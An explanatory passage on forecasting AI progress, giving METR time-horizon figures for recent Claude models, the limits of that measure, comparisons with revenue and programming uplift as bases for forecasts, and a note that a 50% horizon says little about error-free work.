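| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A forecaster who extended the longer trend would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

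METR's time horizon includes the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools, which pre-training loss leaves out. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the measure can no longer rate the strongest models accurately.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compares time horizons with two other bases for forecasts, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up programming. It gives uplift the most weight because the level that would correspond to automated coding is clearer for uplift than for the other two. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and more directly related to coding ability than revenue. Forecasts that don't use loss can also be wrong. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of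 the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress.

A model with a long 50% time horizon is also far from mastery, because it fails half the tasks of that length. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Real failures may not be spread so evenly, but we can't use a forecast of when the 50% horizon will reach a month to predict when models will program without mistakes.
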